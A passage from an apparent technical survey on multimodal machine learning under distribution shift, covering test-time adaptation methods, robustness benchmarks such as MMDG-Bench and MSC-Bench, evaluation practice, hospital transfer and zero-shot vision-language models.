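$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p),$$

so a step downhill always moves $z$ further from zero. It makes right and wrong predictions more confident alike.

Minimizing prediction entropy can shift a fused model's weight towards the corrupted sensor. Suppose the wrong class has logit $z = w_a a + w_v v$, with both weights at 1. Corrupted sound contributes $a = 3$ towards the wrong class, and clean video contributes $v = -1$ towards the right one. The total is 2, so the wrong class has a probability of 0.88. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the weight on sound to 1.31 and lowers the weight on video to 0.90, which raises the wrong class's probability to 0.95. Later steps continue in the same direction.

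### READ

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Adaptation Against Multi-Modal Reliability Bias*, introduced READ to address this problem. It leaves the encoders alone and updates the attention weights that combine sound and video. If $p_i$ is the highest class probability for example $i$ in a batch of $B$, the main loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log\frac{e\gamma}{p_i},$$

which simplifies to the average of $-p_i\log p_i$ at READ's fixed setting of $\gamma = 1/e \approx 0.37$. Minimising it raises $p_i$ if the probability is above 0.37 and lowers it otherwise, so very uncertain predictions become less confident. A second term encourages varied predictions across the batch, to keep the model from giving every input the same label. That term could do harm if a batch really contained one class, as when a robot stays in a kitchen.

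Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to $p_i$ grows as confidence rises above the threshold, and conclude that confident predictions contribute more. However, adaptation changes $p_i$ through the class scores, and the softmax multiplies the gradient on the top score by $p_i(1-p_i)$. The resulting gradient is 0.081 at a probability of 0.9, 0.077 at 0.5 and only 0.010 at 0.99. READ therefore differs from plain entropy mainly because its gradient reverses at low confidence.

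The tests use CAV-MAE on Kinetics50, a dataset of 50 human actions where video is more informative than sound, and on VGGSound, where sound is more informative. With fog added to the Kinetics50 video, accuracy was 46.7% without adaptation and 57.4% with READ. Updating the same attention weights with Tent's loss gave 22.7%, so READ's gain does not come from the choice of parameters alone. Average attention from sound to video also fell by about a fifth under fog, as intended.

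### Newer methods and missing modalities

*Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares READ with later methods, including AdaPGC, which it introduces. The corruption columns average results over 15 kinds of video damage or six kinds of audio damage at the highest severity. The last two columns average results over 15 conditions in which 50% to 90% of the inputs lack a modality.

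| Method | Kinetics50, video corrupted | Kinetics50, audio corrupted | VGGSound, video corrupted | VGGSound, audio corrupted | Kinetics50, inputs missing | VGGSound, inputs missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 59.9% | 69.3% | 56.0% | 25.6% | 64.9% | 47.6% |
| Tent | 59.4% | 69.6% | 55.8% | 4.5% | 65.1% | 44.3% |
| READ | 62.5% | 71.1% | 56.9% | 32.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
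| BriMPR | 65.9% | 72.0% | 57.7% | 36.5% | 64.5% | 45.7% |
| AdaPGC | 66.7% | 73.3% | 57.7% | 37.5% | 66.2% | 48.1% |

Tent collapsed on VGGSound when the more informative modality was corrupted, as in the two-weight example. When VGGSound inputs were missing a modality, all nine earlier methods in the full comparison did worse than no adaptation. With sound missing from 90% of the inputs, READ scored 18.0%, compared with 32.8% for the unadapted model.

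AdaPGC keeps a Gaussian distribution for each class over the sound, video and fused features. It starts from the classifier's weights, so its first predictions match the classifier's, and it updates the means and covariances from the incoming data using the model's own predictions as soft labels. The final answer adds the Gaussian scores to the classifier's scores. If a modality is missing, AdaPGC estimates the fused features $z_F$ from the available ones $z_m$:

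$$\hat z_F = \mu_F + \Sigma_{Fm}\Sigma_m^{-1}(z_m - \mu_m).$$

Suppose that, in a given class, a single feature averages 1 for video and 2 after fusion, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. A video value of 1.6 then gives an estimate of 2.3 for the fused feature. AdaPGC makes one estimate per class and weights the resulting scores by how likely each class is given the available modality.

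For complete inputs, AdaPGC treats the modality whose prediction differs more from the fused prediction as less reliable, and pulls its features towards the other's. In the two-weight example, the fused prediction agrees with the corrupted sound, so this rule would treat the clean video as less reliable. *Decoupling Stability and Plasticity for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses a redundancy score to find the biased modality, then adapts the two modalities differently.

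Some of AdaPGC's lead may come from the experimental settings. AdaPGC processes 16 inputs at a time. The corruption results for READ match those in the 2024 paper, which used batches of 64 and so took a quarter as many steps. AdaPGC also sets the weight on the Gaussian scores to 1 for corrupted inputs and 0.1 for missing ones. A sensitivity test on Kinetics50 supports these values, but a deployed system has no labels for choosing its own.

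Errors can also build up if the model is never reset. *Analytic Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Multi-Modality Corruption* (2024) runs READ through 21 VGGSound corruptions in a row. Under Gaussian audio noise, accuracy was 39.8% when that noise came third and 25.0% when it came third from last. Under wind noise, it was 32.8% early in the sequence and 18.3% late.

*MMEarth-Bench* (2026) adapts the encoder by training it to reconstruct the available modalities, each with equal influence on the update. Because this objective doesn't use entropy, it doesn't push the model toward more confident predictions. However, a damaged modality would presumably influence the update as much as a clean one.

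### Corruption in both modalities and unknown classes

Maharana and colleagues found that existing adaptation methods helped very little when both audio and video were corrupted, and that READ developed a bias towards one modality. Their method, AV2C, learns from low-entropy predictions that differ from recent ones. It improved results on VGGSound but not clearly elsewhere. *Partition-Then-Adapt* separates each batch into reliable and unreliable examples, partly by checking whether the model predicts a label unusually often. It reports gains of 6.1% and 5.8% over the best earlier method on two corruption benchmarks. *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026) extends the problem to many sensors, where the method has no information about which ones are corrupted or how badly.

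Inputs from classes that the model never learned add another difficulty, because lowering their entropy makes the model more confident in an answer that cannot be right. Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization*, give each input a weight based on its entropy $H$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$W = \tanh\big(\beta(H - \alpha)\big), \qquad L = -H\,W,$$

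where $\alpha$ is now an entropy threshold and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight changes. Their method, AEO, lowers entropy below the threshold, raises it above and leaves borderline cases almost unchanged. It also pushes the two modalities' predictions together for inputs that look familiar and apart for those that do not.

The table shows accuracy on known classes and the share of unknown inputs the model accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. The EPIC-Kitchens test uses a new kitchen, and the Kinetics-100-C test corrupts both sound and video.

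| Method | EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy | EPIC-Kitchens, unknowns accepted | Kinetics-100-C, accuracy | Kinetics-100-C, unknowns accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 50.0% | 79.1% | 53.0% | 76.7% |
| Tent | 47.1% | 92.8% | 61.9% | 92.4% |
| READ | 51.3% | 77.7% | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| AEO | 50.9% | 48.7% | 63.9% | 54.1% |

On Kinetics-100-C, Tent raised accuracy by nine points but made the detection of unknown inputs much worse, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown. READ's gain of more than 11 points conflicts with Maharana and colleagues' results, possibly because Dong, Chatzi and Fink paired unrelated types of damage, such as defocus with wind noise, while Maharana and colleagues used damage with a common cause in both modalities.

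The unknown inputs came from a different dataset, which probably made them easier to detect. AEO's benefit for known classes also faded with repeated passes through the data. On HAC, the dataset of human, animal and cartoon actions, its accuracy fell from 59.5% after one pass to 56.8% after ten, barely above the unadapted model's 56.4%. The share of unknown inputs it accepted continued to fall, from 66.8% to 50.5%.

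### When to abstain, drop a modality or adapt

A system should abstain when the remaining inputs are not enough to determine the answer but a person or a further measurement could. A prediction set with several labels is a natural signal to abstain, but answers from single-label sets can be less than 90% accurate. On UR-FUNNY, the average set size was 1.72, so about 28% of the sets had one label, if none were empty. Sets with both labels always include the correct one, so all the errors, 9.8% of cases, came from the single-label sets, which were therefore wrong about 35% of the time. Developers should choose the abstention rule by measuring accuracy on the cases the system would answer, separately for each combination of available modalities.

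Dropping a modality makes sense when the model does better without it, which developers can test on labelled examples of the fault. A severe fault alone is not enough reason. Li and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of accuracy without the damaged modality. On VGGSound, the unadapted model's accuracy was 46.7% with sound missing from half of the inputs and 32.8% with it missing from 90%, which implies about 64% on complete inputs and 29% on video alone. Using video alone would therefore have beaten the 25.6% that the unadapted model reached with corrupted sound, though not READ's 32.4%. In the other three corruption tests, the same calculation suggests that dropping the damaged modality would have lowered accuracy by 2 to 13 points.

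Adaptation is most promising when one modality has changed, the change lasts for many batches and the classes are the same as in training. When a modality is missing, leaving the model unchanged is the safer default, especially if its training included modality dropout. Adaptation invalidates any conformal thresholds set before the update, because the calibration scores came from a different model. If the inputs have changed too, the operator needs some newly labelled cases, because rescoring the old calibration cases is not enough. The operator can also use the new cases to check whether the adapted model still beats a frozen copy of the original, which should be kept running as a fallback.

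## Testing a multimodal model under shift

To decide whether to fuse two sensors, drop one or adapt the model, developers need accuracy figures for conditions outside the training data, which a single score on clean test data cannot provide.

### A test procedure

The steps below start with the reference models, because the later scores mean little without them.

1. Train a model on each modality alone, with the same encoder and as much tuning as the fused model gets.
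2. Train the fused model with ERM and tune it as carefully as any specialised method.
3. Train an oracle, a reference model that learns from labelled data of the target domain, to estimate how much accuracy is attainable there.
4. Remove each modality in turn at test time.
5. Corrupt each modality, then several at once, with kinds of damage absent from training and at three or more strengths.
6. Test on whole domains left out of training, such as another kitchen or hospital.
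7. Measure confidence separately under each of these conditions, including calibration, the ranking of errors and the detection of unknown classes.

An accuracy of 70% in a new domain is good if the best single modality reaches 60% and the oracle 72%, but poor if they reach 75% and 95%.

A corruption test is stronger if it uses a new kind of damage than if it uses a new random draw of the kinds seen in training. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests a driving model on new routes and at fault strengths beyond the training range, but with the same types of fault as in training. Such a test shows how well the model extrapolates to stronger damage, but not how it handles an unforeseen fault.

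### Keeping target data out of model selection

Only the oracle may learn from target labels. Developers should not use them to choose the other models' settings or decide when to stop training, because lucky scores would then look like progress. If they try 11 settings that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each measured score with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the 11 will score about 73.2% on average.

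Validation data from the training domains avoid this problem, but may not distinguish good models from bad ones. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a network for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays had an average AUROC of 0.997 on validation images from its training dataset. An ensemble of five such networks scored 0.629 on each of two outside datasets. Holding out one whole training domain for validation is closer to the real task, if there are enough domains to spare one.

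Target data can also leak into training through duplicate images and pretraining. The tuberculosis study screened for near-identical images across datasets and retrained its models without the suspected duplicates. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) does not use the OpenI dataset to support claims about external performance for an encoder pretrained on it.

### Resampling by clip, patient or site

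Test examples from the same clip or patient tend to succeed or fail together. If each cluster has $m$ examples and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a cluster, then $n$ examples carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 1,000 segments from 50 clips, 20 per clip, with $\rho = 0.5$. They are worth about 95 independent segments. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval is about ±8 points, whereas treating the segments as independent would give ±2.5.

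Resampling whole clusters accounts for this. Each repetition draws 50 clips at random with replacement, keeps every segment of each drawn clip and computes the difference in accuracy between two models. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Golovchits and colleagues analysed their drone clips this way.

Whether to measure variation across patients, hospitals or training runs depends on the claim. Resampling patients shows how precisely a study has measured accuracy at one hospital, but measuring how much accuracy varies between hospitals requires data from several of them. Repeating the training with new random seeds measures variation caused by randomness in training and does not replace either of the other measurements.

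### MMDG-Bench

Dong and colleagues built MMDG-Bench to test whether methods designed for new domains beat ERM under equal conditions. It covers six datasets and three tasks. For action recognition, the domains are three kitchens in EPIC-Kitchens, and humans, animals and cartoons in HAC. HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of a motor running at four speeds, either healthy or with one of five faults. The other three datasets contain video clips with sentiment labels, two in English and one in Chinese, and each dataset is one domain.

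The comparison includes nine methods, six combinations of modalities and 95 transfer tasks. In some tasks the model trains on every domain but one, and in others it trains on a single domain. For each method and dataset, Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among them using validation data from the training domains. They then retrained each method with the chosen settings using two more random seeds. In total they trained 7,402 networks.

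The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains after training on several others. The models for EPIC-Kitchens and HAC used video and sound.

| Method | Main addition to ERM | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | HUST Motor | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | – | 59.78% | 68.93% | 69.90% | 65.63% |
| RNA-Net | Similar feature sizes across modalities | 59.37% | 68.75% | 70.23% | 65.89% |
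| SimMMDG | Separate shared and modality-specific features | 63.44% | 70.81% | 73.83% | 64.68% |
| MOOSA | Extra puzzles and translation between modalities | 63.76% | 70.95% | 78.23% | 66.60% |
| CMRF | Solutions less sensitive to small changes in the features | 63.62% | 69.35% | 74.94% | 66.48% |
| NEL | Limits on one modality dominating the features | 61.31% | 67.94% | 70.55% | 59.98% |
| JAT | Features that hide the domain | 62.98% | 69.75% | 70.88% | 66.14% |
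| MBCD | Modality dropout and distillation | 64.87% | 70.17% | 69.14% | 62.34% |
| GMP | Adjusted gradients for each modality | 62.63% | 68.72% | 77.47% | 62.35% |
| Oracle | Training on the target domain | 71.05% | 92.81% | 99.87% | 75.22% |

The oracle is a useful reference but not a strict upper bound, because it may have little data to learn from. In the kitchen with the fewest clips, it reached 60.23%, less than a point above MBCD's 59.38%. Its near-perfect score on HUST Motor may be inflated, because its training and test segments probably come from the same short recordings. The dataset has only 6.4 seconds of signal for each combination of fault and speed (163,840 readings at 25,600 per second).

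### Are the gains over ERM marginal?

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. That fits the results on HAC and the sentiment data, where the best method gained 2.0 and 1.0 points and closed about a tenth of the gap to the oracle. But it understates the gains elsewhere. MBCD gained 5.1 points on the kitchen data, closing 45% of the gap, and MOOSA gained 8.3 points on HUST Motor, closing 28%.

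A developer cannot count on gains of that size, because the best method changes from task to task. MBCD came first on the kitchen data and last on HUST Motor, while GMP came second on HUST Motor and eighth on HAC. But MOOSA was more dependable than the summary suggests. It had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all 20 comparisons in the main experiments, ten with several training domains and ten with one. These comparisons share data and encoders, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests would.

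When Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoders with transformers, MOOSA lost its advantage and scored about one point below ERM on both action datasets. The best of the five methods they retested beat ERM by 0.7 points on the kitchen dataset and 1.5 on HAC. Changing the encoders had a larger effect, raising ERM's own score by 5.8 points on HAC but lowering it by 3.8 on the kitchen dataset.

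Results vary with the random seed, which makes the small differences less certain. On HAC, the standard deviation over three seeds was 1.59 points for ERM and 1.26 for MOOSA. Dong and colleagues describe the two-point gap as comparable to this variation, but the standard error of a difference between two three-run averages is smaller, about 1.2 points here, and MOOSA ranked above ERM with every seed. A small real advantage for MOOSA on HAC is plausible, though three runs are too few to establish it.

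### Missing and corrupted modalities in MMDG-Bench

On HAC, removing the sound at test time lowered performance by 0.3 to 3.2 points, while removing the video lowered it by 36.5 to 43.9 points. A large drop without video can mean that the model relies too much on video or that the sound contains little information. The unimodal results mainly suggest the second explanation, since a strong audio transformer trained on sound alone reached 28.51%, close to the 28.54% that the fused ERM model reached without video.

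Dong and colleagues also retrained the ERM model with modality dropout, leaving all modalities in some examples. The results show that the original fused model had still failed to learn something.

| Training | Video and sound | Video only | Sound only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 68.93% | 67.10% | 28.54% |
| ERM with modality dropout | 68.88% | 68.17% | 32.68% |

Dropout added 4.1 points of accuracy when video was missing and barely changed the average on complete inputs. Accuracy on complete cartoon clips fell by 1.7 points, which is similar to the variation between seeds. Dropout is easy to try, but here it recovered only a tenth of the accuracy lost when video was missing.

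In the HAC test, blurring the video lowered accuracy by 8.0 to 12.8 points. Adding wind noise to the sound lowered it by at most 4.2 points, and SimMMDG lost no accuracy. But SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh when the video was blurred, so the ranking on clean data was a poor guide to the ranking under blur. Methods that balance modalities were also not consistently more robust to blur. CMRF and NEL, which try to prevent one modality from dominating, lost 9.9 and 11.2 points, while plain ERM lost 8.8. The test includes only these two kinds of damage and does not vary their strength.

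Other tasks had different weak points. In a transfer between two motor speeds, Gaussian noise reduced every method's accuracy to between 17% and 28%, when guessing among the six conditions would give 17%. Removing the sound raised RNA-Net's accuracy from 56.1% to 67.6% but reduced MBCD's from 63.3% to 16.2%. When models trained on English clips were tested on Chinese ones, removing the text never lowered accuracy and raised it by up to 3.3 points, while removing the audio lowered it by up to 30.2 points. Developers therefore have to repeat the removal test for each task and each candidate model.

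### A third modality and other practical advice

On the kitchen dataset, ERM reached 62.88% with video and optical flow, and sound added only 0.1 points. On HAC, four of the nine methods did better with video and flow than with all three modalities. On both datasets, the oracle also scored about one point lower with all three modalities than with its best pair, so distribution shift cannot be the whole explanation.

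For three modalities, Dong and colleagues recommend CMRF, MBCD or GMP, which address modality competition. On HAC, these methods gained 0.6 to 1.4 points over their best pair of modalities. The kitchen results do not support this choice, since SimMMDG gained 3.4 points and MOOSA 2.2, while MBCD gained 0.1 and GMP 0.4. Comparing all three modalities with the best pair is safer than relying on the type of method.

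Another guideline is to collect data from more domains before looking for a better algorithm. Training ERM on two domains instead of one added 8.5 points in the kitchens and 7.4 on HAC, more than any specialised method did. On HUST Motor, going from one speed to three added 27.3 points, but much of this came from including at least one suitable speed. With the single best training speed for each target, ERM would have averaged 65.7%, 4.2 points below its result with three speeds. More domains also meant more training examples, and the benchmark does not separate the two effects.

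Dong and colleagues also improved SimMMDG by aligning its features with written descriptions of how each action looks, sounds or moves. This added 0.7 to 2.9 points on HAC, depending on which modalities were used. Pretrained vision-language models used without further training were much better than the specialised methods on HAC but much worse on the kitchen data.

Individual classes still need to be checked, whichever of these remedies is used. On HAC, every method recognised fewer than 16% of drinking animals. MOOSA had the highest overall accuracy but recognised only 3.2% of drinking cartoon characters, compared with 11.9% for ERM. Dong and colleagues attribute the limited progress to such fragile classes, unequal modalities, unresolved competition and unreliable confidence. The encoder and dropout experiments test parts of this explanation directly, but most of it is inferred from comparing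 results across methods.

### Testing confidence separately

To test error detection on HAC, Dong and colleagues measured how often a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one. SimMMDG scored 82.6%, and CMRF scored lowest at 79.0%. NEL was the least accurate model but scored slightly higher than MOOSA, the most accurate (81.3% against 81.1%). With differences this small, a model's accuracy was of little use for predicting how well its confidence would separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

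A second test measured how well confidence separated HAC clips from unfamiliar kitchen clips. With cartoons as the target domain, all nine methods scored below 50%, so the unfamiliar clips usually got higher confidence than cartoons of known actions. A method can also do well on one confidence test and poorly on the other. On HUST Motor, SimMMDG was the best method at detecting unknown faults, at 81.4%, but the worst at ranking its own errors, at 60.2%.

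These scores measure ranking, so they do not support Dong and colleagues' description of SimMMDG as better calibrated. Calibration and performance at any fixed alarm threshold need separate measurements. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that X-ray models moved to a different dataset typically kept their sensitivity but lost specificity, so they still caught most disease but raised more false alarms. Their AUROC fell much less than their threshold-dependent scores.

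### Camera and lidar corruption in driving

In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that fuse camera and lidar data. Six detect objects in 3D and four map lanes and road edges. The benchmark applies 16 types of corruption, each at three strengths, to the validation set of nuScenes, a driving dataset. Five types, such as dead cameras or missing lidar beams, affect one sensor. Five others, including fog, snow and misalignment, affect both, and six combine a camera fault with a lidar fault.

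The benchmark's resilience score is the percentage of its clean score that a model keeps, on average, under corruption. The last column shows the average score under corruption, which is the resilience score multiplied by the clean score.

| Model | Task | Clean score | Resilience | Average under corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion | Detection | 71.4 | 54.9% | 39.2 |
| SparseFusion | Detection | 73.2 | 60.1% | 44.0 |
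| TransFusion | Detection | 70.8 | 60.1% | 42.6 |
| DeepInteraction | Detection | 69.1 | 59.0% | 40.8 |
| CMT | Detection | 72.9 | 67.2% | 49.0 |
| IS-Fusion | Detection | 74.0 | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| MapTR | Mapping | 62.5 | 55.9% | 34.9 |
| MBFusion | Mapping | 66.1 | 50.8% | 33.6 |
| GeMap | Mapping | 66.5 | 55.3% | 36.7 |
| HIMap | Mapping | 74.3 | 50.3% | 37.4 |

Liu and colleagues find no strong link between a detector's clean score and its robustness, but this depends partly on how robustness is measured. HIMap has the lowest resilience of all ten models, yet its maps were still the best of the four under corruption because it started from a much higher clean score. A developer choosing a model needs both its score under corruption and the percentage of its clean score that it retains.

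Losing some camera views or frames did little harm, while missing lidar beams caused large losses, especially together with a camera fault. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) also found camera faults less damaging than lidar faults, and attributed this to the models' reliance on lidar. With fog or badly synchronised sensors, detector performance fell little at the first two severity levels but sharply at the third. The benchmark has no single-sensor models, so it cannot show when a vehicle would do better to ignore the damaged sensor.

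Resilience figures from different benchmarks are not comparable. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a fall from 74.9 to 68.5 on nuScenes-C, a loss of less than 9%, while CMT, the most resilient detector in MSC-Bench, lost 33%. Both benchmarks corrupt the same dataset, but the corruptions, scoring and models tested differ.

### Transfer between hospitals

*CRUX* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) predicts the survival of 2,157 lung cancer patients from CT scans, microscope images of tissue and a short text that gives only age, sex, smoking history and tumour location. Four hospitals supplied the 1,711 patients for training and internal validation, and a fifth supplied the 446 for the external test. The score is the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first.

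| Inputs and model | Internal validation | Outside hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CT alone | 0.607 | 0.584 |
| Tissue images alone | 0.777 | 0.616 |
| CT and tissue images, concatenated | 0.788 | 0.552 |
| Text alone | 0.714 | 0.732 |
| All three, concatenated | 0.792 | 0.749 |
| CRUX | 0.819 | 0.761 |
| Clinical data with cancer stage and type | 0.743 | 0.772 |

Concatenating CT and tissue features gave a better score than either alone in internal validation but a worse one at the outside hospital. Internal validation could not show this drop because every fold contained patients from all four hospitals. The tissue features also separated the hospitals into distinct clusters, probably because of differences in staining and scanning. CRUX lets CT and tissue features exchange information only through tokens built from the text, which varies much less between hospitals. When Kim and Hwang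 routed the exchange through tissue features instead, a classifier could identify the outside hospital perfectly from the result, and the survival score fell to 0.680.

The evidence for CRUX is weaker than the evidence against plain image fusion. The outside hospital had about 58 deaths, an event rate of 13%, and the external scores have no confidence intervals. CRUX's lead over the best two-input model is only 0.003. Kim and Hwang also compared four ways of linking the images on the outside hospital's data. If those results influenced the final design, CRUX's score of 0.761 overstates its performance. A simple clinical model that included cancer stage and type scored slightly higher, at 0.772. CRUX leaves out stage and type because doctors derive them from the images, but a hospital that already records them would need a reason to use the larger model.

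*AdaFuse* (2026) found a similar problem with lung cancer risk. On an external group of 858 patients, CT alone had an AUROC of 0.771, clinical data alone 0.471 and the two concatenated 0.725. Adaptive fusion raised this to 0.749, still below CT alone. Only about 24 of the patients had a positive outcome, so these differences are also imprecise. Fusion can work well on new patients when the setting stays the same. In an internal test, *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) found that combining chest X-rays with health records worked better than either source alone.

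### What synthetic corruption shows about real failures

Developers can artificially damage one sensor's data while keeping the scene and the correct answer the same, so they can attribute a drop in accuracy to the damage. They can also repeat the test at many levels of damage. Whether the results carry over to real conditions has to be tested, and most of the direct evidence comes from models with a single sensor.

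Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's score on artificially damaged pictures with its score on photographs taken in real bad weather or at night. Across models, the correlation was 0.759 for the average over all types of damage, 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. A broad set of corruptions is therefore a reasonable way to rank models, but artificial fog is a poor guide to which model performs best in real fog. Even when the correlation is high, a model may lose a different amount of accuracy in real conditions than it does on artificially damaged pictures.

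Errors on recorded data also differ from failures on the road, where each steering decision changes what the sensors record next. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) started with 72 camera and lidar perturbations, kept those fast enough to run on live sensor data, and tested them in a full-size car. The car drove at 20 km/h on a public street, using either a camera-based steering network or a separate lidar-based system. For the camera, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failures on the road was 0.56. None of the five combinations of perturbation and strength that looked worst on recordings was among the five worst on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. One kind of lidar noise left 94% of detections intact on average, but at its highest strength the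 car failed after 10% of the route.

Synthetic damage worked better as training data. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the steering network with artificially damaged images, then drove with it on wet ground, in sun glare, with mud on the windscreen and with raindrops. It completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. Training and testing used the same street, though in different seasons, so the result does not show that the network would handle another road.

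The first real conditions to record for a fused model are those that affect several sensors at once, because artificially corrupting each sensor's data separately may miss how their errors coincide. Developers can replay these recordings to compare models, but a system that steers or acts on its own predictions also needs supervised trials in operation.

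## Deciding whether a pretrained vision-language model is enough

All the fusion models compared so far learned their task from labelled examples. If one of the modalities is images, a developer can instead use a vision-language model, pretrained on a very large collection of images and text, without further training. The developer doesn't have to collect data for the task, but has less control over which conditions the training covered.

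### How these models combine image and text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images ($\phi_I$) and one for text ($\phi_T$). Its training is contrastive: it makes the features of a picture more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a picture $x$, the developer writes a sentence $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a kitchen", and computes

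$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\cos(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_k))}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_j))}},$$

where $s$ is a learned scale. With $s = 100$ and similarities of 0.28 for "kitchen" and 0.25 for "office", the probability of "kitchen" is 0.95. The sentences replace the final layer of an ordinary classifier. They describe the possible answers and contain no second measurement of the scene, so CLIP used this way has only one sensor and no backup if the picture is bad.

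Generative vision-language models answer in text. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, describe the usual design as an image encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's features into input for the language model, and the language model. Image and text then mix through attention, which makes this feature-level fusion. But among the eleven open models that Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) compare in *Believing Is Seeing*, Fuyu-8B has no image encoder, and Llama-3.2-11B brings in the image through separate attention layers. None of these designs has a classifier for each modality or an explicit modality weight that a developer could inspect or change.

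### Pretrained models in MMDG-Bench

Dong and colleagues tested three CLIP models and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model, on the two action datasets in MMDG-Bench. The models received no training on either dataset.

| Model | HAC, humans | HAC, animals | HAC, cartoons | HAC, average | EPIC-Kitchens, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 78.99% | 84.66% | 69.27% | 77.64% | 21.04% |
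| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.30% | 92.05% | 72.94% | 85.43% | 29.83% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93.84% | 95.45% | 83.94% | 91.08% | 32.95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 77.89% | 75.00% | 71.10% | 74.66% | 39.71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.59% | 91.47% | 83.02% | 87.03% | 35.69% |
| ERM, video and sound | 75.91% | 77.48% | 53.40% | 68.93% | 59.78% |
| Best specialised method | 79.38% | 78.70% | 54.78% | 70.95% | 64.87% |
| Oracle | 92.75% | 97.16% | 88.53% | 92.81% | 71.05% |

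On HAC, the largest CLIP model closed 93% of the gap between ERM and the oracle. On the kitchen data, every pretrained model scored at least 20 points below ERM. The classes probably explain much of this difference. Sleeping, swimming and running are usually recognisable from a single picture, whereas a hand on a cupboard door could be opening or closing it. First-person views of hands are also probably rarer than cartoons in captioned web pictures.

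The HAC result does not isolate the effect of broad pretraining, because the encoders also differ. With transformer encoders, ERM reached 89.42% on humans, 83.46% on animals and 51.31% on cartoons. CLIP ViT-L/14 was ahead by only 4 points on humans but by 33 on cartoons. The benchmark includes no CLIP model fine-tuned on the source domains and no fusion model with a CLIP image encoder, so it cannot show whether adding fusion to CLIP would help.

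### Is the target domain still a shift?

Cartoons are a new domain for a model trained on clips of humans and animals, but CLIP probably saw them in pretraining. Its 91.08% may therefore reflect how well the pretraining data covered HAC rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar data. A developer who needs only HAC's seven actions can ignore this distinction, but it matters for predicting where else the model will work.

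Researchers first debated why CLIP lost less accuracy than ordinary classifiers on shifted versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately and ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the contrastive loss as main causes. Changing the source of the training images had a substantial effect, and they concluded that the training distribution accounts for most of CLIP's robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question, although it agreed that comparisons must control for the pretraining data.

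In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured alignment, the cosine similarity between a test picture and the text of its correct label before fine-tuning. Alignment predicted whether a fine-tuned model would classify the picture correctly much better than the picture's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data. That second similarity was only a weak predictor, so having similar pictures in the pretraining data is not enough. Teterwak and colleagues used alignment to split five standard image datasets in two.

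| Model | Well-aligned pictures | Poorly aligned pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the pretrained model | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Oracle | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the pretrained model worse on well-aligned pictures, so it erased some useful knowledge. The drop from the first column to the second occurs partly because OpenCLIP classifies by the same similarity that defines the split. But the oracle's 75.8% shows that many poorly aligned pictures can be learned. The widest gap was on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, where OpenCLIP reached 33.2% overall and the oracle 92.4%.

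Oh and colleagues tested generative models, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, under 61 shifts. They changed the pictures, translated the questions into languages such as Korean and Hindi, or did both. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with reference answers. Answer quality fell as the shift grew, and it fell further when both the picture and the question changed.

They also propose a measure, effective mutual information, that allows for differences between domains:

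$$\mathrm{EMI} = I(X; \hat Y) - I(X; Y).$$

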